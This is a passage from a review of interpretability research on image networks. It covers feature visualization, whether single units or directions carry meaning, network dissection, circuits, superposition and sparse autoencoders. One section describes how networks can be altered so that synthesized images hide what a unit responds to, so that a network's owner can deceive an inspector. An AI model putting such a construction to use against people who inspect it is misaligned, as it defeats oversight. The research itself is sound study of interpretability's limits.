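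In 2023, Zimmermann and other colleagues used a task like the one from 2020 to collect more than 120,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, from 2014, and the most recent designs seemed harder. Larger networks and larger training sets didn't help.

Specialists also have trouble interpreting the pictures. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) synthesized images for nine kinds of tissue from a network trained on microscope slides. The network was a transformer, which compares patches of an image with each other instead of sliding filters over it. Four pathologists labeled real slides and synthesized images. Their agreement was 0.75 for the slides and 0.31 for the synthesized images, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

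The pathologists could still recognize fat by its large, empty-looking cells, but they often disagreed about smooth muscle and the connective tissue around tumors. These two tissues also look similar on real slides, so some of the confusion may come from the tissues and not the method. But the drop from 0.75 to 0.31 is large enough that the images evidently lose much of what specialists use.

### Networks altered to mislead

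A picture could also be clear and simply wrong. In 2023, Robert Geirhos and colleagues altered networks so that synthesized images showed patterns unrelated to what the units responded to in photographs. One of their methods exploits the fact that an image in the middle of the search is easy to tell from a photograph. A simplified version of the altered unit computes

ReLU(A − kD) + ReLU(B − k(1 − D))

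Here A is the unit's original response and B is its response to an unrelated pattern, both nonnegative. D is a detector that gives 0 for photographs and 1 for synthetic images, and k is a large number such as 100. If A is 8 and B is 5, then for a photograph the first term is 8 and the second is 0, so the unit responds as it originally did. For a synthetic image, the first term is 0 and the second is 5. Activation maximization starts from noise, so it moves toward the unrelated pattern and never shows what drives A.

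Somebody has to build such a circuit deliberately, so it matters mainly when a network's owner might want to deceive an inspector. But Geirhos and colleagues also found that synthesized images and photographs produce very different activity inside ordinary, unaltered networks. This casts doubt on the synthesized images from those networks too, because such an image may excite a unit by a route that photographs rarely use.

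They also proved that knowing which images excite a unit most and least is enough to predict its other responses only for a very small set of functions, which excludes neural networks in general. For example, let x be the amount of some pattern in an image, from 0 to 10, and suppose one unit's response is x and another's is ReLU(10x − 90). Both units give their lowest response, 0, to an image without the pattern and their highest, 10, to an image full of it, so the same two images show the extremes of both. But at x = 8, the first unit's response is 8 and the second's is 0.

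If we knew that the response rises in a straight line, we could work out every response in between from the two extremes. A known limit on how fast the response can change would also help, but only near the extremes. The proof covers every function a network could compute, and trained networks may be more predictable than that. The 82% in the first test with human viewers suggests that they often are. But we can't tell from the picture alone whether a particular unit is predictable.

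### Images that follow the statistics of photographs

Recent methods constrain the images more tightly. MACO, which Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced in 2023, represents the image as a sum of waves. It fixes each wave's strength at a value typical of photographs and adjusts only its phase, which determines where its peaks fall. This prevents the search from adding too much fine detail.

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, used MACO to visualize the six units that contributed most to a classification. They then checked whether the classifier gave the synthesized image the same class as the original. The classes matched for 92% of images with a ResNet-50, but only 11% with a vision transformer.

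Replacing the transformer's units with features from a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that represents a layer's activity using features of which only a few are active at once, raised its figure to 99%. The same change lowered the ResNet-50's figure to 83%. These results show that the images carry the signal the classifier uses, but not that a person can read it, since an image of meaningless noise could score just as well.

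Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to searching for a single best image at all, because the most exciting image may be very unlike anything that normally excites the feature. They draw a sample of images instead, with probability

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(βs(x))

where p(x) is the probability of image x among natural images, s(x) is the feature's response, and β sets how strongly the response counts. Of all the distributions with a given average response, this one stays closest to natural images by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

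Imagine that only three images exist:

| Image | Natural probability | Response | Probability with β = 1 | Probability with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Less common | 0.09 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

Activation maximization without a penalty would always pick the rare image. Sampling favors it more as β grows but still includes the others.

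Nobody can list the probabilities of real images, so Zhou and colleagues approximate them with a diffusion model, which starts with noise and removes it step by step to produce an image. They nudge each step toward a higher response from the feature. They tested this on 100 random features of DINOv3, a recent image network from Meta, against MACO and DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes a generator produce images that excite the feature. They adjusted the three methods to produce similar levels of response.

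Raters who didn't know which method made the images described what each set of four had in common and scored its clarity from 1 to 4. The four human raters gave the new method an average of 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer. Descriptions of its images also agreed slightly more with one another, in an analysis that included two AI raters.

These images are clearly easier to read, but they are not necessarily more accurate. A diffusion model produces realistic objects whatever the feature, and raters may find it easier to name something that four realistic images share. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the model may favor natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns that the network uses.

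The rating study also left out photographs, which had outperformed synthesized images in the 2020 task. Repeating the 2020 and 2021 tasks with both these new images and photographs would show whether the extra realism helps people predict what a feature does.

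## Whether single units are the right things to visualize

Nearly all of these pictures, projected or synthesized, start from a single unit or feature map, on the assumption that it represents something. But the next layer adds up many units with different weights, and a sum such as 0.6 times unit 12 minus 0.8 times unit 40 might be as meaningful as either unit alone.

Researchers call such a sum a direction. If you plot a layer's responses to an image as a point, with one axis for each unit, the sum measures how far the point lies along a line through the origin. For a single unit, that line is one of the axes. If the axes aren't special, the 2013 pictures show arbitrary directions, and other directions chosen at random would have given equally good pictures.

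Six studies of AlexNet and its close relatives between 2013 and 2017 bear on this, and at first sight they disagree.

### Rows of similar images

*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) came out in the same month as the deconvnet paper. It used a copy of AlexNet to find objects in photographs. A separate program drew about 2,000 boxes around possible objects in each photograph, and the network processed each box. To see what the units in layer five had learned, Girshick and colleagues treated each unit as an object detector. They ranked about 10 million boxes by how strongly each activated the unit, dropped boxes that overlapped a higher-ranked one, and displayed the top 16.

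The main figure from Girshick and colleagues shows six of the layer's 256 units. One responds to people, one to text, one to red blobs and one to shiny reflections. Another responds to both dogs' faces and arrays of dots. They concluded that the layer combines a small number of units tuned to particular classes with a distributed representation of shape, texture, color and material, in which many units jointly encode each property. They picked the six units to be representative, so the figure can't show how common each kind is.

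A month later, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, challenged the focus on units. (Fergus was one of the colleagues, so he co-wrote both the deconvnet paper and this objection to its starting point.) They compared the images x that gave the largest values of

φ(x) · eᵢ and φ(x) · v

where φ(x) is the list of a layer's responses to x. The list eᵢ has a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere, so it picks out unit i, while v is a list of random weights.

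They first tried this on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The top images for each of four units shared some feature, such as a rounded lower stroke, and so did the top images for each of four random directions. AlexNet gave a similar result with ImageNet's validation photographs. They concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's whole space of responses rather than in its individual units.

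This evidence is weak because Szegedy and colleagues judged the rows by eye, with no score and no raters who were blind to which rows came from units. With only ten digits, the ten high-scoring images in a row would also very likely share some stroke.

A deeper problem is that the top images for almost any direction will tend to look like one another. Krizhevsky and colleagues had shown that photographs with similar lists of responses near the top of AlexNet usually contain the same kind of object. Suppose two photographs of sailing ships produce the responses 9, 0, 7 and 8, 1, 7 in three units. With the random weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.8, their weighted sums are 10.1 and 9.3. If one photograph ranks near the top, the other probably does too, whatever the weights are. A row of similar top images therefore mostly shows that the layer gives similar images similar responses. This equally weakens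 the arguments for random directions and for single units when they are based on such rows.

### How many units it takes to recognize a class

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, objected to top images for another reason. In a collection with 1,000 cats, a filter's ten strongest responses might all be to cats, while it responds to the other 990 no more than it does to chairs. Agrawal and his colleagues looked instead for "grandmother cells", a neuroscience term for cells that respond only to one specific thing, such as a person's grandmother. A grandmother cell for cats has to respond strongly to all cats and to nothing else.

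They recorded each layer-five filter's largest response to each labeled object from 20 classes. They ranked the objects by response and scored the filter by average precision, which is high only if nearly all the objects in a class rank above nearly everything else. Only a few classes, including bicycles, people, cars and cats, had a single filter that detected them well.

Next, they trained a linear classifier for each class on all 256 filters, ranked the filters by the size of their weights, and trained new classifiers on only the top few. The table shows how many filters eight of the classes needed to reach 50% and 90% of the full set's average precision.

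| Class | Filters for 50% | Filters for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Dog | 2 | 30 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Horse | 10 | 45 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the code is mostly distributed, with a few grandmother cells. Their counts of the filters needed are probably somewhat too high, because ranking filters by weight doesn't always find the smallest set that works.

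The conclusion is right about classes, but it doesn't imply that individual filters are meaningless. A perfect wheel detector would do badly on this test because it responds to buses and bicycles as well as cars, and misses cars whose wheels are hidden. Even a network made entirely of clear detectors for wheels, fur, windows and legs would need many of them to recognize a horse. The study also didn't compare filters with random directions, so it doesn't show whether individual filters are more meaningful than those directions.

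### Objects in a network trained on scenes

Parts are hard to test for because nobody knows in advance which ones will be useful to a network. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, avoided this problem with a network trained to recognize scenes, because the parts of a scene are ordinary objects with names. The network had AlexNet's layout and learned from 2.4 million photographs, which were labeled with 205 scene categories such as "bedroom" but not with the objects they contained.

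For each unit, they showed paid workers the 60 images that activated it most strongly, with only the area that affected its response visible. They found this area with a finer version of Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion test, covering small patches at about 5,000 positions in each image. After pooling, a layer-five unit could in principle respond to an area 195 pixels wide, but the area that affected it averaged 72 pixels wide.

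The workers named what the images had in common and marked those that didn't fit. About 60% of the units in each layer passed the cutoff of more than 75% of images fitting. In layer five, 15 units detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected different types of lamp, while 115 of the layer's 256 units didn't detect objects. A network with the same architecture trained on ImageNet had fewer object detectors, though 15 of its units detected dogs.

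The scene network seems to have learned the objects most useful for recognizing scenes. The number of units for each kind of object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the best clue to a scene, but only at 0.54 with how often it appeared in photographs.

To check the workers' labels, Zhou and colleagues used the units to mark out objects in photographs where people had already outlined every object. Many units matched the outlines well. This is better evidence than the rows of 60 images because it also counts objects that a unit misses. But they didn't test random directions either, so their finding that many units are readable is compatible with Szegedy's claim that other directions in the layer are readable too.

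### Rotating the axes

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, made the missing comparison. They assembled a collection of images in which people had labeled 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and textures, and a program had labeled colors. For each unit, they found the level that its response exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. They enlarged the unit's feature maps to the size of the images, marked every pixel above that level, and compared the marked area with the labeled area for each concept:

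score = pixels in both areas / pixels in either area

A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04. This cutoff is lenient, since two areas of 100 pixels each that share only 8 pixels score 8/192, or 0.042. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cutoff altered the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked. They also had people check the labels for units whose meaning raters agreed on. In layer five, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of descriptions written by people. In layer one, they accepted only 37% of the automatic ones, because the list of concepts has few words for edges.

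They then rotated the layer's axes, which replaces its units with an equal number of directions at right angles to each other. For example, if a layer has two units, A for dogs and B for wheels, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the two new values in the last columns.

| Image | A | B | (A + B)/√2 | (B − A)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 8 | 0 | 5.7 | −5.7 |
| Dog 2 | 6 | 1 | 4.9 | −3.5 |
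| Wheel 1 | 0 | 8 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Wheel 2 | 1 | 6 | 4.9 | 3.5 |

The rotation loses no information. Subtracting the second new value from the first and dividing by √2 gives A again, and adding them instead gives B. A later layer could include this step in its weights and compute exactly what it did before, so the rotated network would be just as accurate.

We can score each column by the two images with the strongest responses. For A these are both dogs and for B they are both wheels, so each matches its concept perfectly. For the first new direction they are one dog and one wheel. Its score for "dog" is 1/3, because three images are either dogs or in its top two, and only one is both. For the second new direction they are both wheels. The layer had perfect detectors for two concepts before the rotation and for only one afterwards.

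The number of distinct concepts across the whole layer falls after a random rotation. If random directions were as meaningful as units, the number would stay about the same, although the particular concepts might change. Someone who looked only at the second new direction would miss this loss, because they would see a clean row of wheels and might decide that directions work as well as units.

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units in layer five of the scene-trained AlexNet, and the number of distinct concepts fell by 80%. When they rotated the axes gradually, the number fell as the angle grew. This is strong evidence against Szegedy's claim, at least for this layer.

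AlexNet's use of ReLU is also a reason to expect the axes defined by single units to be special. ReLU is applied to each unit separately, so rotating a layer before ReLU and rotating it back afterwards gives different responses. The axes that training produces are therefore not arbitrary. By contrast, rotating the word vectors to which Szegedy and colleagues had compared their result changes nothing important.

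The 80% figure counts distinct concepts, so part of the drop could come from several directions matching the same concept. The list of concepts is also fixed, so a direction that responded to round brown things would count as a failure, although a person might easily see the pattern.

How special the axes are also seems to depend on training. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's responses during training, raised the scene network's top-1 accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but substantially reduced the number of distinct concepts its units matched. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalization lets the axes rotate more easily during training. It can't be the only factor, though, because ResNet-152 also uses it and matched more concepts than AlexNet. That may be partly because ResNet-152's last convolutional layer has many more units, since tripling the units in AlexNet's layer five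 also produced more detectors.

A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), takes the units that people could describe and sorts them by what they detect. Of the 57 such units in the scene network's first layer, 36 detected colors and two detected objects. In layer five, 114 of the 194 units detected objects. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) later found many interpretable units in newer networks, including some that generate images.

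A unit can match a concept without contributing much to the network's output. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) treats a unit's contribution as a separate question, which rows of images and overlap scores cannot answer.

### Matching units between networks

Another way to test whether the axes are arbitrary is to train the same network several times. If they were, a unit from one run would seldom have a counterpart in another.

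In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four undivided copies of AlexNet from different random starts, with top-1 accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of each other. For each unit in one network, they found the unit in the same layer of another network whose responses to the validation photographs had the highest correlation with its own.

| Layer | Units with a match above 0.5 |
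|---|---|
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 4 | 8% |
| 5 | 25% |

At a correlation of 0.5, one unit's responses account for only a quarter of the variation in the other's. Most units in layer four have no counterpart that matches even this loosely.

Li and colleagues then tried to predict each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network, with a penalty that favored using few of them. Fairly good predictions needed an average of 4.7 units in layer one and 2.5 in layer two. They described the first two layers as a mixture of a local code, in which single units have counterparts in both networks, and a "slightly distributed" code, in which small groups of units span the same subspace along different axes. For those units, it may be better to visualize the group than any single member.

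The predictions for layers three to five were poor, and it isn't clear why. In layer five, the error was 0.484 without the penalty and 0.436 with a moderate one. A fit without a penalty can use any weights that a fit with one can, so its error should have been at least as low. The fitting most likely hadn't finished, so the errors may understate how much these layers have in common.

### Why the results differ

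The studies examined very different parts of each unit's range:

| Study | Responses examined | Comparison with other directions |
|---|---|---|
| Girshick and colleagues | 16 strongest of about 10 million | none |
| Szegedy and colleagues | a few of the strongest | random directions, by eye |
| Agrawal and colleagues | all | none with random directions |
| Zhou and colleagues (2014) | 60 strongest images | none |
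| Li and colleagues | all | indirect, through a second network |
| Bau and colleagues | strongest 0.5% | random rotation, by counting concepts |

Units look more meaningful in studies that examine only their strongest responses. The rows shown by Girshick's and Zhou's teams leave out a unit's moderate responses, as do Zeiler and Fergus's blocks of nine. In Szegedy's study, the same selection also makes random directions look more meaningful, for the reason given with the sailing ships. The rotation test is fairer because it applies the same 0.5% cutoff to both units and directions, but it can't show whether units keep their advantage at weaker response levels.

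Selection may also explain an apparent conflict over layer five. When Bau and colleagues retrained the scene network from new random starts, it had about the same number of detectors each time, yet Li and colleagues found that three quarters of the units had no good match. Two units that both respond most strongly to dogs' faces and differently to everything else would count as detectors of the same thing but have a low correlation. The networks could also have similar numbers of detectors without having the same ones.

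The choice of layer probably matters too. Szegedy and colleagues write about high-level units and the last feature layer, which in AlexNet would be fully connected, while the rotation test used layer five. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) found that units in the two hidden fully connected layers tend to respond to a variety of concepts. An image synthesized for one of them blended a yellow dog with a bathtub. Units in these layers may be no better than random directions. One could test this by showing raters top images from units and from random directions in both layers, without telling them which were which.

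Weaker responses also seem to matter, because much of the useful information is evidently in which units respond at all. Agrawal and colleagues replaced every positive response in layer five with 1, which removed the difference between weak and strong responses, and trained new classifiers on the result. Mean average precision on the 20 classes fell only from 65.6% to 60.8%. The same change in layer seven lowered it from 74.1% to 73.7%. About 28% of the responses in layer five are above zero, far more than the 0.5% that the rotation test examined.

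Recent evidence from language models is mixed. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of one model's neuron responses to zero at each step, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 models. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed 37.9% of its neurons at each step, and the largest 21.5%. These networks are very different from AlexNet, but in all of them the share of responses that matter is far larger than the nine out of 8.5 million that Zeiler and Fergus showed for each layer-five map.

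The closest thing to a new test on image networks is in Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. It reports that almost none of the units in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 are easy to interpret, but that 99% to 100% are after changes to the design, with the same size and training data. This supports the earlier finding that a network's design and training affect how readable its units are. It doesn't contradict Szegedy, who claimed only that random directions are as readable as units. Showing that the units in the improved network are special would require rotating that layer too and counting how many of the resulting directions are easy to interpret.

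## From feature pictures to circuits and the dispute over neurons

Top photographs, synthesized images and rotation tests show what a unit responds to, but not how the layers below produce that response or how the layers above use it. In *Zoom In*, published in March 2020, Olah, Cammarata and four colleagues at OpenAI proposed studying the weights between units as closely as the units themselves. They asked what would come of spending thousands of hours tracing every neuron in a network and its connections. Their examples came from InceptionV1, the 2014 Google network used for the synthesized images of 2017. The essay belongs to the Circuits thread, which later included the study of branch specialization.

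### Features, circuits and universality

Olah and colleagues made three claims, which they called speculative and deliberately stated strongly. They modeled these on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" claims that features are the basic units of a network. It defines a feature as a direction in a layer's responses, often just one neuron. This definition is compatible with both sides of the earlier dispute, in which Szegedy's team favored directions and Bau's found single units special. The paper also claims that weights connect features into circuits that people can read, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained for different tasks, an idea it calls universality.

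The evidence for universality was the weakest. Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet as well as InceptionV1, and had seen a couple of simple features recur in networks trained on scenes instead of ImageNet, but they called this evidence anecdotal. They also doubted that earlier studies, such as Li and colleagues', had settled the question by matching correlated units between networks. A detector for fur and one for dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same photographs without being the same feature.

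### Seven tests of a curve detector

The essay's main example is a family of units in an early layer, mixed3b, that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit prefers a curve at a different angle. Olah and colleagues gave seven reasons for believing that these units really detect curves:

| What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|
| Synthesized images | curves |
| ImageNet photographs | strong responses to curves at the expected angle, moderate ones to imperfect or slightly turned curves |
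| Artificial drawings | responses only near the expected angle, and none that were strong for straight lines or sharp corners |
| Rotated photographs | as one unit's response fades, that of the unit for the next angle rises |
| Weights from earlier layers | a readable procedure for detecting curves |
| Weights to later layers | units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces draw on the curve detectors |
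| Weights set by hand | an artificial detector that behaves much like the learned one |

Zeiler and Fergus had printed only the strongest responses, so the moderate ones add evidence that was missing in 2013. The hand-set weights are even more persuasive, because someone who had misunderstood the unit would probably have built something that behaved differently. Even so, Olah and colleagues allow that a curve detector might have a rare or weak second use. They also didn't know the purpose of many small weights leading into these units.

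A person might have guessed in advance that the network would detect curves, but not that the same part of it would contain high-low frequency detectors. These respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, which probably helps to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Network Dissection could easily miss a unit like this because its list of concepts has no label for what the unit detects.

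### Reading the weights of a circuit

To read the weights above the first layer, the circuits researchers first work out what each feature map below responds to.

The curve detectors in mixed3b draw mainly on simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. The weights from one early curve detector to a later one at the same angle form a 5 × 5 grid, and the large positive weights lie along the curve that the later unit responds to. A short piece of curve at the right angle raises the later unit's response anywhere along that line. The weights from early detectors for the opposite angle are negative along the same line.

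To see what the negative weights are for, suppose five positions lie along the curve. At each, the later unit has a weight of 1 on the early detector for the matching angle and −1 on the one for the opposite angle.

| Image | Matching early detector | Opposite early detector | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right curve | 2 at all five positions | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| A straight line across three of the positions | 1 at each of the three | 1 at each of the three | 0 | 0 |
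| A curve bending the other way, touching one position | 0 | 2 at that position | −2 | 0 |

Each early detector also responds weakly to straight lines, but the responses of the two kinds of detector cancel out. With positive weights alone, the response to the line would have been 3.

In a detector for another angle, the whole pattern of weights is rotated to match. This regularity is hard to explain as something people merely read into the picture. The grids are slightly idealized, though, because InceptionV1 computes this connection in two steps with a ReLU between them, and Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together as if the ReLU weren't there.

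Another circuit spans four layers and recognizes dogs' heads. One chain of units responds to heads facing left and another to heads facing right, and each chain suppresses the other. Some units at the end of the circuit respond to both. The layer-five pictures in 2013 had shown dogs in many poses, and this circuit is one way a network can produce a unit that responds across poses. The circuit somewhat surprised Olah and colleagues, since training could instead have produced a unit that responds to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

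Claims about circuits are easier to refute than captions on feature pictures, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing one of its weights.

### How much came from AlexNet and the deconvnet

The Circuits thread clearly takes its overall picture of a network from the early work. Its introduction, *Thread: Circuits* (Cammarata, Carter and colleagues, 2020), starts from what it calls the original narrative of deep learning, in which neurons build more and more abstract features. Zeiler and Fergus's sequence of corners, textures, dogs' faces and whole objects illustrates that narrative well. *Zoom In* also argues that, since everyone accepts that networks trained on photographs learn Gabor filters in the first layer, it would not be very surprising if later layers had standard features too.

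In a more recent paper from the same line of research, Tigges and colleagues list Zeiler and Fergus, along with Le's and Bau's teams, among the early researchers who found neurons closely aligned with recognizable concepts.

The essay's synthesized images go back to a 2009 report by Erhan and colleagues, which the essay cites. None of the seven tests uses a deconvnet or any other projection back from a photograph. Olah and colleagues say that all their work on InceptionV1 is indebted to Alex Mordvintsev, one of the creators of DeepDream. They credit visual neuroscience with the use of photographs that strongly excite a neuron, artificial drawings, and tuning curves, which plot a cell's response as one property of the image changes. They also thank the vision scientist Brian Wandell for pressing them about tuning curves and about studying families of neurons together. They took the idea of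 a motif, a small pattern of connections that recurs across a large network, from systems biology.

The block of nine top photographs has a source older than the 2013 deconvnet work, in the study of living cells. In one respect, the circuits work is closer to the 2012 AlexNet paper than to the deconvnet. AlexNet's 96 tiles are pictures of weights, so they show what each filter computes rather than how it responded to particular photographs. Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights in 2018, and he and his colleagues extended that kind of reading to layers where the weights no longer apply to pixels.

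### One neuron for cats and cars

Some neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated, and Olah and colleagues call these neurons polysemantic. Unit 55 in InceptionV1's layer mixed4e, for example, responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. They rejected the idea that it detects some subtle property shared by cats and cars, because the synthesized images showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things.

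Polysemantic neurons make circuits much harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relationships.

The essay based its explanation of them on a circuit for cars. A unit in layer mixed4c responds to cars by detecting windows in the upper part of its receptive field and wheels in the lower part. In the next layer, the car signal goes to a number of units that seem to respond mainly to dogs, rather than to another car unit. Olah and colleagues named this superposition and proposed that it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons.

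In an invented example, neurons A, B and C respond to poodles, beagles and huskies respectively, and a car excites all three moderately. In the next layer, a car unit computes ReLU(A + B + C − 1) and a poodle unit computes ReLU(A − B − C).

| Photograph | A, B, C | Car unit | Poodle unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Poodle and car | 1.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

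Three neurons represent four features, and the next layer can separate the features as long as only one is present. When a poodle and a car appear together, both units give the wrong value.

The interference shrinks as the number of neurons grows. In this example, the direction for cars is only 55 degrees from the direction for poodles. A car feature spread evenly over 400 neurons would be 87 degrees from each of them, so it would barely interfere with any one of them. A layer with n neurons has at most n directions exactly at right angles to one another, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

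### Untangling the neurons with a second network

If superposition is common, a picture of a single neuron shows a mixture, and researchers need some way to find the separate features. The most widely used method is the sparse autoencoder. It describes a layer's responses a as a sum of directions d₁, d₂, … in amounts f₁, f₂, …, and its training minimizes

E = ‖a − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)‖² + β(f₁ + f₂ + …)

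The amounts can't be negative, each direction has length 1, and there are usually many more directions than neurons. The first term is the squared error, and the second favors descriptions that use few features. Olshausen and Field solved almost the same problem in 1996 to get striped patterns from photographs, but they used pixels instead of a layer's responses.

In the invented case, a car produces a response of 0.6 in each of the three neurons. The autoencoder could describe this as 0.6 of each breed, with amounts that add up to 1.8. It could also add a direction for cars, pointing equally along all three neurons, and use 1.04 of that. The car direction gives a lower E, so training favors it. But E would be just as low if no later unit responded to cars, because E does not depend on what the rest of the network does with the responses.

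*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied the method to the network where the problem had arisen. The autoencoder found fairly readable features that were not visible in single neurons, including new curve detectors at angles between those of the known ones. It also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. The new curve detectors are the best evidence, because the gaps between known detectors made it possible to predict what should fill them, and there is no particular reason that a method that only invented tidy patterns would match that prediction. Gorton describes the work as a very early report and says the examples are probably typical, but did not test this systematically.

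### A different reading of the same neuron

In October 2026, Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the company Goodfire, withdrew the paper's account of superposition. In a 26,000-word essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that the famous examples were mistakes, caused partly by flaws in InceptionV1's design and partly by poor visualization tools.

*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (October 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone), reports that in the reanalysis the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. According to the article, foxes' pointed faces, jets of flame, the noses of cars and the spray from a fireboat excite the neuron, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

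To reach this reading, Cammarata's team adjusted the penalties in activation maximization so that the search stayed close to the activity patterns that real photographs produce. They argue that older searches took shortcuts to a high response, which added whiskers and fur to the pictures because ImageNet contains so many animals. They also looked at what drives the neuron's value furthest below zero, and required an explanation to fit both the strongest positive and the strongest negative responses.

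This correction is plausible, since earlier work had already found that synthesized images can excite a unit through pathways that photographs rarely activate. But the new images also depend on settings that researchers chose, and people can find a V in many photographs. The V explanation must also account for the cats' legs in the 2020 description, which fit it less obviously than a fox's face does. Plain drawings of V shapes, with no animal or vehicle, would be a stronger test, as would cars photographed from the side.

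Evidence from suppression also needs care. InceptionV1 applies ReLU to each response, so the next layer receives zero for both a ball and a blank wall. Knowing what suppresses the neuron helps people work out what its weights measure, but the network does not use the difference between the two images.

The car circuit matters more to the dispute because it was the original evidence for superposition. According to Leiphone, the supposed dog units respond to symmetrical things facing the camera, as many dogs and cars do in photographs. Synthesized images of these units had shown dogs because the training photographs contain far more dogs than cars. Cammarata's team traced the signal and switched off parts of the circuit, and found that the signal reached both units that classify cars and units that classify dogs.

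In the invented case, superposition depends on the car unit that computes A + B + C − 1. Without such a unit, spreading the car over three neurons neither hides a car feature nor saves any neurons. Cammarata says that no later neuron in InceptionV1 uses the combination from the 2020 example. He also says that the example was the only such circuit he and Olah found, and that to his knowledge nobody has published another. This is a serious objection to the example, and others can check it because the network's weights are public. It is a weaker objection to superposition in general, because researchers who believed the question was settled had little reason to collect more examples.

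### Growth by small steps

Cammarata's alternative explanation, which he calls recursive generalization, is that neurons come to respond to neighboring features during training. In a language model, a neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only its responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

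Almost any two things can be linked by enough small steps, so a story told afterwards about how a cat neuron came to respond to cars as well would prove very little. But the idea is partly testable, because researchers can save a network repeatedly during training and check whether each new response grows out of an earlier one. Cammarata reports that he did this with retrained copies of the original InceptionV1, and that the least readable neurons he could find were growing into reasonable neighboring areas.

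If he is right, his account explains why the neuron responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself", which makes the mixture less arbitrary. But anyone who wants to predict the neuron's responses still needs a description that covers both.

### InceptionV1 with more room and with less

Cammarata attributes the disorder of the original InceptionV1 to a learning failure that made its later layers overflow. Design changes that engineers had developed to help deep layers learn made 99% to 100% of the network's last-layer neurons readable as a side effect.

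Better tools may explain part of the difference from the original network, because the figure of almost no readable neurons dates from the first studies of InceptionV1, and the tools have improved since then. Leiphone reports that the new tools make even the original network considerably more readable. But Cammarata still gets messy deep layers when he retrains the original design, so the tools can't account for the whole difference. Two groups of raters could measure how much is due to the design if each group judged both networks with the same tools, without knowing which was which.

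Cammarata also varied the network's size over a 300-fold range. He found that neurons in smaller networks represented broader categories, not the mixtures of unrelated things that superposition would lead us to expect. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, where a large one has several for different kinds.

In a harsher version of this test, he cut mixed3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Leiphone reports that all ten were readable. One detected curves and rings, combining what had been ten separate detectors for curves at different angles, and two others detected round shapes.

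This result counts against the simplest version of the superposition hypothesis, in which crowding alone is enough to cause superposition. But *Zoom In* proposed that features can share neurons when they rarely appear together. Curves at different angles appear together in nearly every photograph, so superposition would work badly in an early layer full of curves. Squeezing a late layer, where the features are things like cars and dog breeds, would be a fairer test.

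The same article reports that sparse autoencoder features responded to a several times broader range of things than the original neurons did, and suggests that the autoencoders may have created these features. Gorton's missing curve detectors are a problem for the strongest version of that suggestion. To settle the question for a particular feature, researchers could remove it from the layer's responses and check whether later layers change as its description predicts.

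### Evidence from language models

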